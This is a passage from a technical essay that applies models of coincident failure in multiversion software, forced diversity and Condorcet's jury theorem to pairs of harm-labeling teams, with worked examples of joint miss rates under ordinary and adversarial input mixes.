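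If one team misses an item, the other misses it 39% of the time (0.0199/0.051). Misleading items are only 4% of all harmful items, but they are 47% of those that the first team misses. Hard items are another 35% of the first team's misses, and clear items are the remaining 18%. The second team's chance of missing an item that the first team missed is therefore 0.47 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.18 × 0.01, which again comes to about 39%.

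The example also shows which improvements would reduce joint misses. If training eliminates every mistake on clear items, one team misses 4.2% instead of 5.1%, but the share that both miss is still 1.98%. Their errors now overlap more, with the second team missing 47% of what the first one misses. Halving the difficulty of misleading items, from 0.6 to 0.3, reduces joint misses to 0.91%. A developer who tracks only each team's overall error rate could easily focus training on the wrong items.

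### False alarms have their own difficulty

Harmless items can also be difficult. Let φ(x) be the probability that a randomly drawn team wrongly labels harmless item x as harmful. Strigini and colleagues use the same equations for both kinds of error. But φ is a separate function, because the features that make a harmful item look harmless usually differ from those that make a harmless item look harmful. For example, two teams might miss the same disguised drug advertisements but disagree about crime fiction.

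In a one-out-of-two system, overlapping false alarms are a slight advantage, and the model shows how large it is. Adding the two teams' rates counts the items they both flag twice, so

P(either flags) = 2E[φ] − E[φ²] = 2E[φ] − (E[φ])² − Var(φ)

The variance now has a minus sign, so the more the difficulty varies, the fewer items at least one team flags. As another invented example, suppose φ is 0.02 for 96% of harmless items and 0.5 for the other 4%, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. One team wrongly flags 3.9% of harmless items, and at least one of two teams flags 6.8%, compared with 7.7% if their false alarms were independent.

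Overlap reduces false alarms by 0.9 percentage points and increases missed harm by 1.7 points. The first figure is a share of harmless items and the second a share of harmful ones, and there may be far more harmless items. With 100 harmless items for every harmful one, the overlap in these examples prevents about 51 false alarms for each additional miss. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad a miss is.

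### Drawing teams separately from one population

The derivation treats the two teams as independent draws from one population. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, call this the independent sampling assumption and doubt that real projects satisfy it. Developers often have similar educations and use the same reference books, and a manager's corrections to the specification reach every team.

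An influence violates the assumption if it could have turned out differently and affects both teams at once. Similar schooling among all the teams a developer could have hired does not violate it, because the effect is already part of θ, as a higher difficulty for items that this schooling covers badly. A manager's explanation of an ambiguous rule can violate it. If good and poor explanations are equally likely, and a team misses a certain item with probability 0.1 after a good one and 0.5 after a poor one, then any one team misses the item 30% of the time. Two teams with separate managers both miss it 9% of the time, but two teams with the same manager both miss it 13% of the time, so the product rule fails even for a single item.

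*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026), a case study of a satellite catalogue, describes an extreme case in which two supposedly separate ways of checking the data used the same table of constants, so they could never disagree about the meaning of a status code. Two labeling teams would come close to this if they started from the same machine-generated labels and accepted most of them. Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes a similar point about people who read a machine's verdict before forming their own view.

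Complete isolation is not always best, because contact between teams can also help. Salako and Strigini note that correcting an error in the specification removes a likely cause of faults from every version, although it may also spread one view of the problem. If the manager in the example always explained the rule well, two teams would both miss the item only 1% of the time, even though they heard the same explanation.

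Correcting finished work involves a similar trade-off. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) extend the model to include testing and repair. If every repair is perfect, testing cannot make any input more difficult, but it may increase or decrease the variation in difficulty across inputs. They expect back-to-back testing, in which developers run two versions on the same inputs and compare the results, to make each version more reliable but the versions less diverse.

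Suppose that the two teams in the labeling example compare their labels and correctly settle every disagreement. Each team's misses fall from 510 to 199, and both teams now miss the same items. That improvement matters to a developer who trains a classifier on one set of labels. But a one-out-of-two system built directly on both sets still misses 199 harmful items, because comparing labels cannot reveal an item that both teams got wrong.

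### A fixed mix of items

Eckhardt and Lee also assume that inputs arrive independently, with fixed probabilities. Whether two programs fail independently depends on those probabilities as well as on the programs. Ghanem, who applies the model to AI systems that write code and AI systems that check it, therefore treats independence as a property of a pair under a given input profile. He proposes measuring it by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate the product rule gives. A ratio of 1 means independence, and the ratio in the labeling example is 7.6.

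If all the harmful items were misleading, θ would be 0.6 for every item and the ratio would fall to 1. The teams would fail independently, and 36% of the items would get past both. A low ratio therefore doesn't guarantee safety. Someone who chooses inputs deliberately can change the mix of items, and so change both the ratio and the number of misses.

The mix can also affect θ itself. Strigini and colleagues point out that cancers made up less than 1% of cases in the screened population but a much higher proportion in clinical trials of the screening program, and that this difference may change how the specialists perform. Annotators who find harm in half the items may likewise judge differently from annotators who rarely find any.

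### Averages and particular pairs

E[θ²] is the joint failure rate averaged over all the pairs of teams a developer might have ended up with. In the example with five inputs, its value is 0.0037, but no pair of programs has that joint failure rate. Programs 2 and 3 always fail together, at a rate of 0.0085, while programs 1 and 4 never fail together. If two teams each write one of the four programs with the given probabilities, there is a 42% chance that their programs have no failures in common and a 30% chance that both teams write the same program, which the model allows.

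Eckhardt and Lee wrote that finding some pairs of programs that never fail together does not refute their model, just as two heads in two tosses do not prove that a coin is biased. Similarly, the Hong Kong experiment found no overall excess of joint failures, but it had only four faulty programs, too few to refute the model.

Pairs in the 1986 data differed widely in how often they failed together. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, examined the 162 pairs of one Virginia program and one Irvine program. On average, the pairs failed together 30 times as often as the product rule predicts. But all the joint failures occurred in 36 pairs, the only ones whose failures were positively correlated. In another 54 pairs, both programs failed, but never on the same input. In the remaining 72, at least one program never failed.

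Popov and colleagues also argue that independence is the wrong benchmark, because what matters is how often the finished system fails. The 162 pairs that did 30 times worse than independence would predict still did 64 times better than the average single program. This is a fair point, especially for very reliable programs. If two programs each fail once in a million inputs, a joint failure rate 30 times what the product rule predicts is still three in 100 billion. Dependence matters more in practice at error rates like those in the labeling example, where it leaves 2% of harmful items undetected.

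A developer cannot use the model to predict how often two particular teams will miss the same items. Littlewood and colleagues consider θ practically impossible to estimate for a new software project, because estimating it would take many separately written programs. Labels are cheaper than programs, and ratings from many annotators can give a rough idea of which items are difficult, although the items that are difficult for individual annotators may not be the ones that are difficult for teams.

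A developer who has hired two teams can have both label the same sample and count the harmful items they both miss. In the example, we would expect about 20 joint misses among 1,000 harmful items, compared with two or three under independence, so a sample of this size would reveal the problem. However, the count depends on the accuracy of the reference labels. If a third team drawn from the same population supplied them, it would also miss about half of the items that the first two both miss (E[θ³]/E[θ²] = 0.0103/0.0199), and the count would leave those items out.

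## The Littlewood–Miller model and deliberately different methods

In the Eckhardt–Lee model both teams come from the same population, so an item that is hard for one team is equally hard for the other. A developer can try to change this by requiring the teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes, instead of merely having them work separately. Engineers call this forced diversity. Airbus used it for the A320's flight control software, according to Littlewood and colleagues. In labeling, one team might judge each item as a whole while another works through a checklist.

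Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to this case in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). They found that versions written by different methods can, in theory, fail together less often than independent versions would.

### A difficulty function for each method

A method, in this model, is the set of constraints under which a team works. Each method makes some programs more likely than others, so methods A and B have their own probabilities, S_A(π) and S_B(π), of producing program π. That gives two difficulty functions:

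θA(x) = Σ v(π, x) S_A(π) and θB(x) = Σ v(π, x) S_B(π)

θA(x) is the probability that a program written by method A fails on input x. The teams still work in isolation, an assumption that a shared harm policy can undermine. For any single input, then, the product rule holds as before:

P(both fail on x) = θA(x) × θB(x)

Averaging over the input profile gives P(both fail) = E[θAθB]. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

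P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

If the two methods are the same, the covariance becomes a variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is the average of (θA − E[θA]) × (θB − E[θB]), a product that is negative for any input that is harder than average for one method and easier than average for the other. If these inputs outweigh the rest, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than the product rule predicts. In the extreme case, the two methods never fail on the same input, so the pair never fails, however unreliable the individual programs are.

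Two real teams always differ in some way, so the Littlewood–Miller formula applies to any two isolated teams. Salako and Strigini warn that this alone is no reason to expect few joint failures.

### Two candidates for the second team

In the earlier labeling example, team A missed 1% of clear harmful items, 30% of hard ones (threats in unfamiliar slang) and 60% of misleading ones (disguised drug advertisements). That came to 5.1% overall, and two such teams both missed 1.99%. Suppose the developer can replace the second team with one of two others, which also miss 5.1%:

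- Team B1 is better at spotting disguised advertisements but worse at slang. Its θ is 0.01 for clear items, 0.6 for hard ones and 0.15 for misleading ones.
- Team B2 is rarely fooled by either but rushes through anything that looks routine. Its θ is 0.056, 0.01 and 0.01.

Out of 10,000 harmful items, the expected misses are:

| Kind of item | Items | A | B1 | Both A and B1 | B2 | Both A and B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
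| Clear | 9,000 | 90 | 90 | 1 | 504 | 5 |
| Hard | 600 | 180 | 360 | 108 | 6 | 2 |
| Misleading | 400 | 240 | 60 | 36 | 4 | 2 |
| All | 10,000 | 510 | 510 | 145 | 514 | 9 |

With B1, the pair misses 1.45% of harmful items, about a quarter less than with two A teams but more than five times the 0.26% that independence would give. B1 does better than A on one kind of hard item and worse on the other, but both kinds remain harder than average for both teams, so the covariance is still positive (about 0.012).

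With B2, the pair misses 0.09%, roughly a third of the figure for independence. The covariance is negative (about −0.0017) because B2 finds A's hard items easier than the clear ones. A second team that missed 5.1% of every kind of item would only bring the covariance to zero. Being much better than A at the hard items isn't enough to make it negative. B1 misses only 15% of misleading items where A misses 60%, but that is still 15 times its rate on clear items. Slang and disguise probably make items harder for most people, so a team like B2 may be difficult to find.

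Much of B2's advantage also comes from how little item difficulty varies for it, not from its difference from A. Two separate teams that both worked like B2 would jointly miss only 0.28%. Replacing one of them with A lowers this to 0.09%, a useful reduction but much smaller than the one from 1.99% to 0.28%.

A pair of teams with zero covariance can miss fewer items than a pair with negative covariance. If a second team missed 1% of every kind of item, its covariance with A would be zero, and the pair would miss 0.05%, less than A and B2 miss together. On harmless items, where overlapping errors are a slight advantage, a negative covariance does a little harm.

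### When mixing methods is the better choice

A short proof shows what a developer can expect without knowing the difficulty functions. The square (θA − θB)² is never negative, so neither is its average, E[θA²] + E[θB²] − 2E[θAθB]. Therefore

E[θAθB] ≤ ½ (E[θA²] + E[θB²])

The left side is the joint failure rate of a mixed pair. The right side is the average of the joint failure rates for a pair of A versions and a pair of B versions. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, concludes that a manager who has no reason to prefer either method, and would otherwise pick one at random for both teams, should give each team a different method if this does not cost much more.

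If the two single-method pairs are equally good, the mixed pair is at least as good as either. It is strictly better unless each input that occurs is equally difficult for both methods.

"Equally good" has to refer to the pairs. Littlewood and colleagues sometimes state the condition as equal reliability of the single versions, which is not quite sufficient. A team using a new method might miss 4% of clear items, 10% of hard ones and 22.5% of misleading ones, which again comes to 5.1% overall. Two such teams jointly miss 0.41% of items, but one of them paired with A misses 0.76%, so the developer would do better to use the new method twice.

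Mixing also fails to help if one method is better on every input, since replacing either team with a worse one can only add joint failures. A weak method can do harm even if it is weak on very different inputs. Suppose a team misses half of the clear items and 40% of all the others. Its covariance with A is negative, because it finds A's hard items slightly easier than the clear ones. But it misses so much that pairing it with an A team lets through 2.13% of harmful items, compared with 1.99% for two A teams. Conversely, Littlewood and colleagues point out that two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses may make a better pair than the two best methods.

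For larger one-out-of-n systems, which fail only if all n versions fail, Littlewood and Miller proved that developers should use all available methods and spread them as evenly as possible. With three methods (A, B and C) and five versions, AABBC is better than AAABC. The proof requires that swapping the methods' roles makes no difference, so AAABC must be exactly as good as BBBAC, for example. Real methods will hardly ever satisfy this exactly. Under a weaker condition, Salako showed that when there are as many methods as versions, using each method once is at least as good, on average, as choosing at random among all the allocations that repeat a method.

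### No such rule for majority voting

None of this carries over to systems that need two votes out of three. Littlewood and Miller found simple rules for them only under conditions that nobody could check in practice. To see what can go wrong, suppose there are three methods and three kinds of tricky item, each kind making up 1% of harmful items. Each method misses 90% of the items in two of these kinds and catches all other harmful items. The tricky kind it catches completely is different for each method.

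| Arrangement | Missed harm |
|---|---|
| One team | 1.80% |
| Majority of three teams, same method | 1.94% |
| Majority of three teams, three methods | 2.43% |
| One-out-of-three, same method | 1.46% |
| One-out-of-three, three methods | 0% |

When the three teams share a method, they are all weak on the same two kinds of item. When each team uses a different method, every kind of item has two teams that are weak on it, and they usually outvote the team that gets it right. In a one-out-of-three system, one correct team is enough. But a developer who pays for different methods and then takes a majority vote could end up with a worse system than a single team would have provided.

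### Correlations in real data

Littlewood and Miller also estimated the correlation between difficulty functions from two sets of programs. The correlation was positive in data from Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment and negative in data from an experiment by Knight and Ammann, who had deliberately seeded programs with errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the second case rather contrived, but it shows that negative correlation is possible. Finding it took 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other, far more than any real project would have.

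A more useful experiment tested people on finding faults, a task much closer to labeling than programming is. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses data from a study of railway signaling software. Computer science students received basic instruction in signaling, then half learned to check code by reading it and half learned to test it. After the researchers excluded some participants, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. Each participant examined two programs that each contained eight faults of a kind real signaling contractors had made. For each fault, the share of checkers who missed it estimates θA, and the share of testers who missed it estimates θB.

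| Expected share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

A mixed pair did best on both programs, even though checkers were better than testers. On the first program the covariance was slightly positive (0.0040), so mixing can help without negative correlation. On the second it was clearly negative (−0.0381). There, 81% of the checkers but only 28% of the testers missed one fault, while 15% of the checkers and 94% of the testers missed another. With only eight faults in each program, a few different faults could have changed either sign. The mixed pair's advantage is more convincing because it was fairly large on both programs.

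The difference depended partly on the type of fault. Four of the 16 faults involved the labels for train routes over particular stretches of track. Checkers missed 70% of these and testers missed 29%, but checkers missed 33% of the other faults and testers missed 55%. A developer who found a similar pattern in harm labels could use it to choose a second method.

Averages for whole categories can mislead, however, because they hide how much difficulty varies within each category. When Littlewood and colleagues repeated the calculation with these two classes instead of the individual faults, the expected share missed by both checkers fell from 24.4% to 20.7%, which is too low. Squaring a team's overall miss rate for "threats" or "drugs" will likewise underestimate the share that two such teams would both miss.

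Between programs, clearly negative correlation has been rare. Salako gives a formula that helps to explain this. For two particular programs, the covariance of their failures equals

P(both fail) × P(neither fails) − P(only the first fails) × P(only the second fails)

If each program is the only one to fail on one input in 1,000, the second term is one in a million. A joint failure rate only slightly above that makes the correlation positive, so very reliable programs have to avoid joint failures almost entirely to keep it negative. Labeling teams make more mistakes, so they can have more joint misses before the correlation turns positive. If the first team alone misses 5% of harmful items and the second alone misses another 5%, the correlation stays negative until they jointly miss about 0.28%.

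The methods may also have been too similar. Salako discusses thousands of contest programs written in C, C++ and Pascal. Their failures remained positively correlated on average, and Salako suggests that changing the language does not make people program differently enough. Ron and colleagues similarly concluded that varying the agent system, the model and the language of agent-written programs had not amounted to a different method in Littlewood and Miller's sense. Of the 121 pairs of these programs that failed on exactly the same inputs, 81 combined two different languages. The pairs of human-written and model-written programs that Almeida and colleagues studied come closer, since some pairs failed together less often than independence would predict. But they also note that experimental evidence on forced diversity is scarce, especially for large populations of programs.

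In their review, Littlewood and colleagues advise looking for a second method that is just as good on average but strong where the first is weak. They concede that developers seldom know where each method is weak. Even if developers know which mistakes people make with a method, they may not know how often those mistakes will cause failures in use. Combining methods makes this harder. Two programming languages and two ways of testing make four possible methods, and knowing how the languages differ and how the tests differ isn't enough to work out how the four methods differ. For labeling, a pilot study like the railway experiment would be fairly cheap, and researchers have already compared some labeling methods.

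### Forced diversity as insurance

For a developer who knows none of this, Popov and colleagues analyzed the worst case, in which using different methods does nothing to reduce the overlap between the teams' errors.

Suppose that the developer wants to miss no more than 2% of harmful items. A one-out-of-two system never misses more than its better team does, so it can exceed the limit only if both teams exceed it. In the worst case, it exceeds the limit every time that both teams do. Let qA be the probability that method A produces a team over the limit, and qB the same probability for method B, where A is the better method. If the developer requires one team of each kind, and the teams work separately, the risk of exceeding the limit is at most

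qA × qB

If the teams choose for themselves, and each picks A with probability α, the risk is at most

(α qA + (1 − α) qB)²

If qA is 5% and qB is 50%, forcing diversity limits the risk to 2.5%. The limit is 7.6% for teams that choose by coin toss and 3.4% for teams that pick the better method 70% of the time. In general, forcing gives the lower limit as long as α is less than 1/(1 + √(qA/qB)), which is 76% in this example. Forcing never gives a higher limit than a coin toss, whatever the values of qA and qB.

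Forcing the teams to use different methods can also lower the limit by much more than it can raise it. If both teams would have chosen A, forcing one of them to use B raises the limit from 0.25% to 2.5%. If both would have chosen B, forcing one of them to use A lowers it from 25% to 2.5%. Forced diversity therefore helps protect a developer who cannot tell which method will turn out badly.

Popov and colleagues illustrate this with C and Pascal programs for Factovisors, the divisibility problem that Almeida and colleagues also used. They considered only programs that failed on at most 1% of inputs. Among these, 45 of 217 C programs and 3 of 29 Pascal programs were faulty. Joint failures occurred in 2.3% of pairs formed without regard to language and in 1.6% of pairs that combined C with Pascal.

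This gain came from guaranteeing every pair a Pascal program, which was less likely to be faulty, and not from different faults. When both programs in a pair were faulty, the mixed pairs avoided joint failure only 24% of the time, compared with 40% for pairs formed without regard to language. With only three faulty Pascal programs, the percentages could easily have come out differently, but they show how forced diversity can help even when it fails at its main purpose of making faults differ.

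The choice is harder for a developer who has good evidence that one method is better. Having both teams use that method gives the lowest worst-case risk, 0.25% in the example, but loses the chance that a different method would catch what the better one misses. Popov and colleagues have no theory that predicts how much a different method would help, so a developer would have to measure it.

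## When an adversary chooses the inputs

Littlewood and colleagues point out in their review of software diversity that engineers cannot predict a program's reliability under one input profile by testing it under another. An adversary, unlike most users, chooses requests to make a filter fail. This can shift the profile Q(x) toward items where the difficulty function θ(x) is high, even if θ itself does not change.

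### A harder mix of items

In the invented labeling example, suppose that adversaries change the mix of clear, hard and misleading items from 90%, 6% and 4% to 50%, 30% and 20%. A team's miss rates for the three kinds stay at 1%, 30% and 60%, so

P(one misses) = 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.215

P(both miss) = 0.5 × 0.01² + 0.3 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.099

| | Ordinary mix | Harder mix |
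|---|---|---|
| One team misses | 5.1% | 21.5% |
| Both teams miss | 1.99% | 9.9% |
| Both would miss if independent | 0.26% | 4.6% |
| Ratio to independence | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Correlation between the teams' misses | 0.36 | 0.31 |

With the harder mix, joint misses rise fivefold, but the ratio of joint misses to the number expected under independence falls from 7.6 to 2.1. This ratio equals 1 + Var(θ)/(E[θ])², where θ is the miss rate for each kind of item. It falls because the variance only triples while the square of the average miss rate grows almost 18-fold. The correlation coefficient hardly changes. Neither the ratio nor the correlation, measured on ordinary traffic, is much help in predicting how many harmful items will get past both teams under attack. A developer who knows the miss rates for each kind of item can at least redo the calculation for any mix.

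### The adversary's best target

An adversary who knows both teams well will send only the kind of item with the largest θA(x)θB(x). The table compares pairs of teams from the earlier examples. B1 is good at spotting disguised advertisements but weak on slang, and B2 is good at both but careless with routine items.

| Pair | Both miss, ordinary mix | Both miss, harder mix | Both miss, best target only |
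|---|---|---|---|
| Two A teams | 1.99% | 9.9% | 36% (misleading items) |
| A and B1 | 1.45% | 7.2% | 18% (hard items) |
| A and B2 | 0.09% | 0.24% | 0.6% (misleading items) |
| Two B2 teams | 0.28% | 0.16% | 0.31% (clear items) |

Replacing an A team with B1 halves the adversary's best chance, which then comes from slang instead of disguised advertisements. If B1 got even better at advertisements, joint misses on ordinary inputs would fall, but the adversary's best chance would stay at 18%.

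The last two rows swap rank when an adversary chooses the inputs. On ordinary traffic, A and B2 have a negative covariance and miss a third as much as two B2 teams. Against an adversary who knows which kind of item to target, they miss about twice as much as those teams, because A is so weak on misleading items. Covariance is an average over the input profile, and that average no longer applies when an adversary sends only one kind of item. A developer who expects attacks should therefore compare pairs by their highest overlap on any kind of item.

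Mixing methods still limits the worst case. The largest value of θAθB cannot exceed the largest θA times the largest θB, so a mixed pair's worst case is never above the geometric mean of the worst cases for the two single-method pairs. For A and B2 that limit is 3.4%. How many items get through also depends on what the adversary knows. An adversary who has studied only team A would send misleading items to A and B1, and 9% would get through instead of 18%.

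All of this assumes a one-out-of-two system. In a cascade, fooling either team is enough, so using different methods lets the adversary choose which team's weaknesses to exploit. Team A alone misses at most 60% of any kind of item, but a cascade of A and B1 misses 72% of the hard ones.

### Probability and deliberate attacks

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that probability applies to attacks, although security engineers have often objected that it doesn't because attacks are deliberate. They compare this objection with an older claim that software failures are "systematic" and therefore not random. In their view, "deliberate" and "systematic" describe how a failure comes about, and it is still uncertain when the next one will happen. The attacker doesn't know whether what she plans to try will work, and the owner, who may know the system well,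 doesn't know what attacks are coming. Since many of these events happen only once, they treat probability as a strength of belief. They want to use it to compare designs in ways that hold over a wide range of assumptions, and to make experts lay out their reasoning where others can criticize it, but they don't expect precise forecasts from it.

Besides separate development and forced diversity, they describe tailored diversity, in which the designer knows which threats get past one layer and chooses another layer that is especially strong against those threats. Hiring B2 to work alongside A would be an example.

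Their main example is a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of attack, where an alarm from either is enough. If QA|i and QB|i are the two detectors' miss rates for attacks of type i, then

P(both miss) = Σ P(type i) × (QA|i × QB|i + covariance within type i)

The covariance within a type is zero if at least one detector finds all attacks of that type equally difficult. Where nobody can vouch for that, a cruder limit still holds, because two detectors cannot both miss more than the better one misses:

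P(both miss) ≤ Σ P(type i) × min(QA|i, QB|i)

On the ordinary mix, this gives at most 3.3% for A and B1 and 1% for A and B2. By the same reasoning, the rate for any mix cannot exceed the largest of the minimums, which is 30% for A and B1 and 1% for A and B2. These limits are looser than 18% and 0.6%, but they require only separate measurements of each team, and they hold even if a shared manager misleads them both.

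But an adversary may also choose within a type. If "misleading" covers some items that almost every team misses, an adversary who finds them will succeed more often than the average for the type. Littlewood and Strigini therefore ask for detectors to be measured by type of attack, perhaps in fine categories, and complain that most published tests gave only averages.

An ordinary sample contains too few misleading items to put a tight limit on the joint miss rate for such items. In the example, only about 40 of 1,000 harmful items would be misleading. Even if A and B2 never both missed one of those 40, their joint miss rate on misleading items could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 misleading items without a joint miss, so the developer has to collect them deliberately. The relabeling project used a shifted sample of this kind, starting from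 prompts that a strong classifier had got wrong.

### What antivirus engines miss together

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues measured joint failures on inputs made by attackers in *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (2012). They collected 1,599 malicious programs from decoy computers in 2008 and submitted each one to 32 antivirus engines daily for up to 30 days. They dropped the six worst engines to avoid overstating the benefit of diversity.

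None of the other 26 engines caught everything, but 80 of the 325 pairs did when an alarm from either engine counted. Pairs typically failed about a tenth as often as single engines. Of the three-engine combinations, 52% missed nothing when one alarm was enough, compared with 4.6% when two engines had to agree.

Every pair missed less than 1% of its tests overall, but on at least one day a single malicious program got past 14 of the 26 engines, and therefore past 91 of the 325 pairs. Using only the ten best engines did not solve this problem. They had almost no trouble with at least three quarters of the programs, but the hardest programs still had a difficulty of at least 0.5. An attacker who could recognize those hardest programs in advance would have faced a much weaker defense than the averages suggest.

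The attackers in this study had not designed their programs to beat a particular pair of engines, so the study doesn't show what a well-informed adversary could do. It also included no harmless files, so it gives no false alarm rates.

Other security research suggests that the kind of difference between versions matters a great deal. Han, Gao and Deng, in *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, examined more than 6,000 vulnerabilities published in 2007. Most products that could substitute for one another either did not share the flaw or could not be compromised with the same attack code. But when a single product ran on several operating systems, its versions shared the flaw more than 80% of the time. Two labeling teams in different cities that use the same guidelines and training would probably be closer to this second case.

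In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues set out to reduce the highest overlap directly. Their system automatically produces variants of a program, runs them on the same input and checks for differences in behavior. For certain classes of attack, they construct the variants so that no single input can compromise all of them. θAθB is then zero for every input in the class, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing among them. This method depends on knowing exactly how an attack works on a machine. Nobody has comparable knowledge of why people misread a disguised request, so a developer of harm labels can look for low overlap but has no way to guarantee it by design.

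Diversity can also give attackers more targets. A column in Communications of the ACM questions whether running a mixture of operating systems reduces vulnerability, noting that two different pumps improve reliability only if one is enough to do the job, they fail separately, and they differ in fundamental ways. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, work out the trade-off for a motor controller with three encrypted channels. An attacker needs two channels to take over the motor but only one to read secret data. If one of five available encryption products has a fatal flaw, a designer who uses a single product has a 20% chance of picking it. Using three different products makes a takeover through that flaw impossible but raises the chance that some channel leaks to 60%.

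### Attackers who learn

A more serious objection is that these calculations treat the list of possible inputs as given. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) raise this objection to their own approach in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*. Software engineers can in principle list every input a program might receive, but an attacker sometimes tries to invent one nobody has thought of. Attackers also drop approaches that fail and learn from them, so security never has a fixed input profile. For example, someone who has tried half of all possible passwords without success has learned something she could sell to another attacker.

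Littlewood and Strigini's partial answer is that the owner of an ordinary system also meets inputs he failed to anticipate, and they are not sure that human ingenuity is more perverse than nature. They leave the matter to experiment, which has not settled it. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), a survey of work from 1981 to 2008, found it "strikingly unclear" whether most methods of measuring security were valid. Littlewood and Strigini also concede that statistics can hardly predict a one-off attack by a hostile government.

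The objection seriously weakens any forecast of how many attacks will succeed next year. It has less force against the comparison by best target, which needs no profile. But that comparison needs miss rates for every kind of item, including kinds that nobody has invented yet. The 0.6% for A and B2 is the worst case only among the three kinds in the example, and an adversary might invent a fourth that both teams usually miss.

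### The cost of finding a joint miss

Adversaries rarely know the best target at the start. Finding it takes time, money and skill, so Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues propose measuring security by the effort an attacker spends before a breach instead of the time between failures.

Gashi and colleagues calculate how much effort a second barrier adds. Let τ be the share of all possible encryption keys that an attacker can afford to try, so that she finds a single key with probability τ. If she needs two different keys, her best plan is to finish one search before starting the other. Having found one key after using up a share s, she finds the other with probability τ − s, and adding this up over all values of s from 0 to τ gives

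P(both found) ≈ τ²/2

An attacker with a 20% chance of finding one key has a 2% chance of finding two with the same effort, and needs about three times the effort to get back to 20%. But if she can make enough guesses to try every possible value of one key, she still has a 50% chance of finding both. A second barrier therefore helps a lot when the first is already fairly strong, but not much when the first is weak.

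Labeling teams offer less protection than separate keys do. Gashi and colleagues assume that finding one key doesn't help an attacker find the other, and they warn that their result may change if it does. In the labeling example, an item that one team misses has a 39% chance of getting past a similar team, compared with 5.1% for a harmful item picked at random. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) uses a model of attacks on networks and similarly finds that assuming independent vulnerabilities overstates the effort an attacker needs. It also finds that correlation helps the attacker most when the software is poor, which is discouraging for labeling because its error rates are high.

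As a rough guide, suppose that each attempt uses a new item and succeeds or fails separately from the others. The average number of attempts before one gets past both teams is then 1 divided by the joint miss rate:

| Pair | Attempts with ordinary harmful items | Attempts with the best target |
|---|---|---|
| Two A teams | 50 | 3 |
| A and B1 | 69 | 6 |
| A and B2 | about 1,080 | about 170 |

With B2, an adversary has to make many more attempts, which takes more resources and gives the developer more chances to notice. But the extra attempts are needed only for the first success. Littlewood and Strigini point out that once attackers discover a hole, they may exploit it intensively until somebody fixes it, and they can also share it.

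It therefore matters how quickly the developer repairs a joint miss, as well as how rare such misses are. Using different teams can also speed up the repair. Bishop and colleagues found that antivirus companies took different lengths of time to recognize the same new program, so a system that acts on any engine's alarm is exposed only until the first company recognizes it. Similarly, in a one-out-of-two labeling system, one team's correction is enough to fix a joint miss, provided that the developer retrains that team's classifier and it learns to recognize similar items.

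## Majority votes when voters share causes of error

Labeling projects often settle a label by majority vote, as NVIDIA did for *Aegis2.0*, and a developer with three or more teams could combine their labels the same way. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, proved a theorem about when more votes bring a group closer to the truth.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

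Suppose that n jurors vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct, and that n is odd so that there are no ties. A juror here is anyone with a vote, including an annotator or a labeling team. The theorem has two premises:

- Independence: learning that some jurors voted correctly does not change the probability that the others did.
- Competence: every juror votes correctly with the same probability p, and p is greater than one half.

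The probability of a correct majority is then

P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of n. According to the theorem, this probability rises as the group grows and approaches 1. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a large group is almost certain to be close to p, and therefore above one half.

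Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if 100,000 voters were each right only 51% of the time, the majority would be correct with probability 0.99999999987. Large democracies would then hardly ever be wrong about a yes-or-no question. Dietrich and Spiekermann find this implausible and blame the premise that voters are right or wrong independently of one another.

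### Why fixing the truth is not enough

Many versions of the theorem require only that the votes be independent once the correct answer is fixed. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show why even this condition usually fails. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted "not guilty" will suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. This can happen even if the jurors never spoke to one another, because they all saw the same evidence.

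The evidence is a common cause of jurors' votes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), jurors also share surroundings, such as noise or heat, and ways of looking at a question that come from a common language or method. Annotators similarly read the same words with the same amount of context and apply the same harm policy. The wording of a disguised drug advertisement, for example, pushes every annotator toward "harmless".

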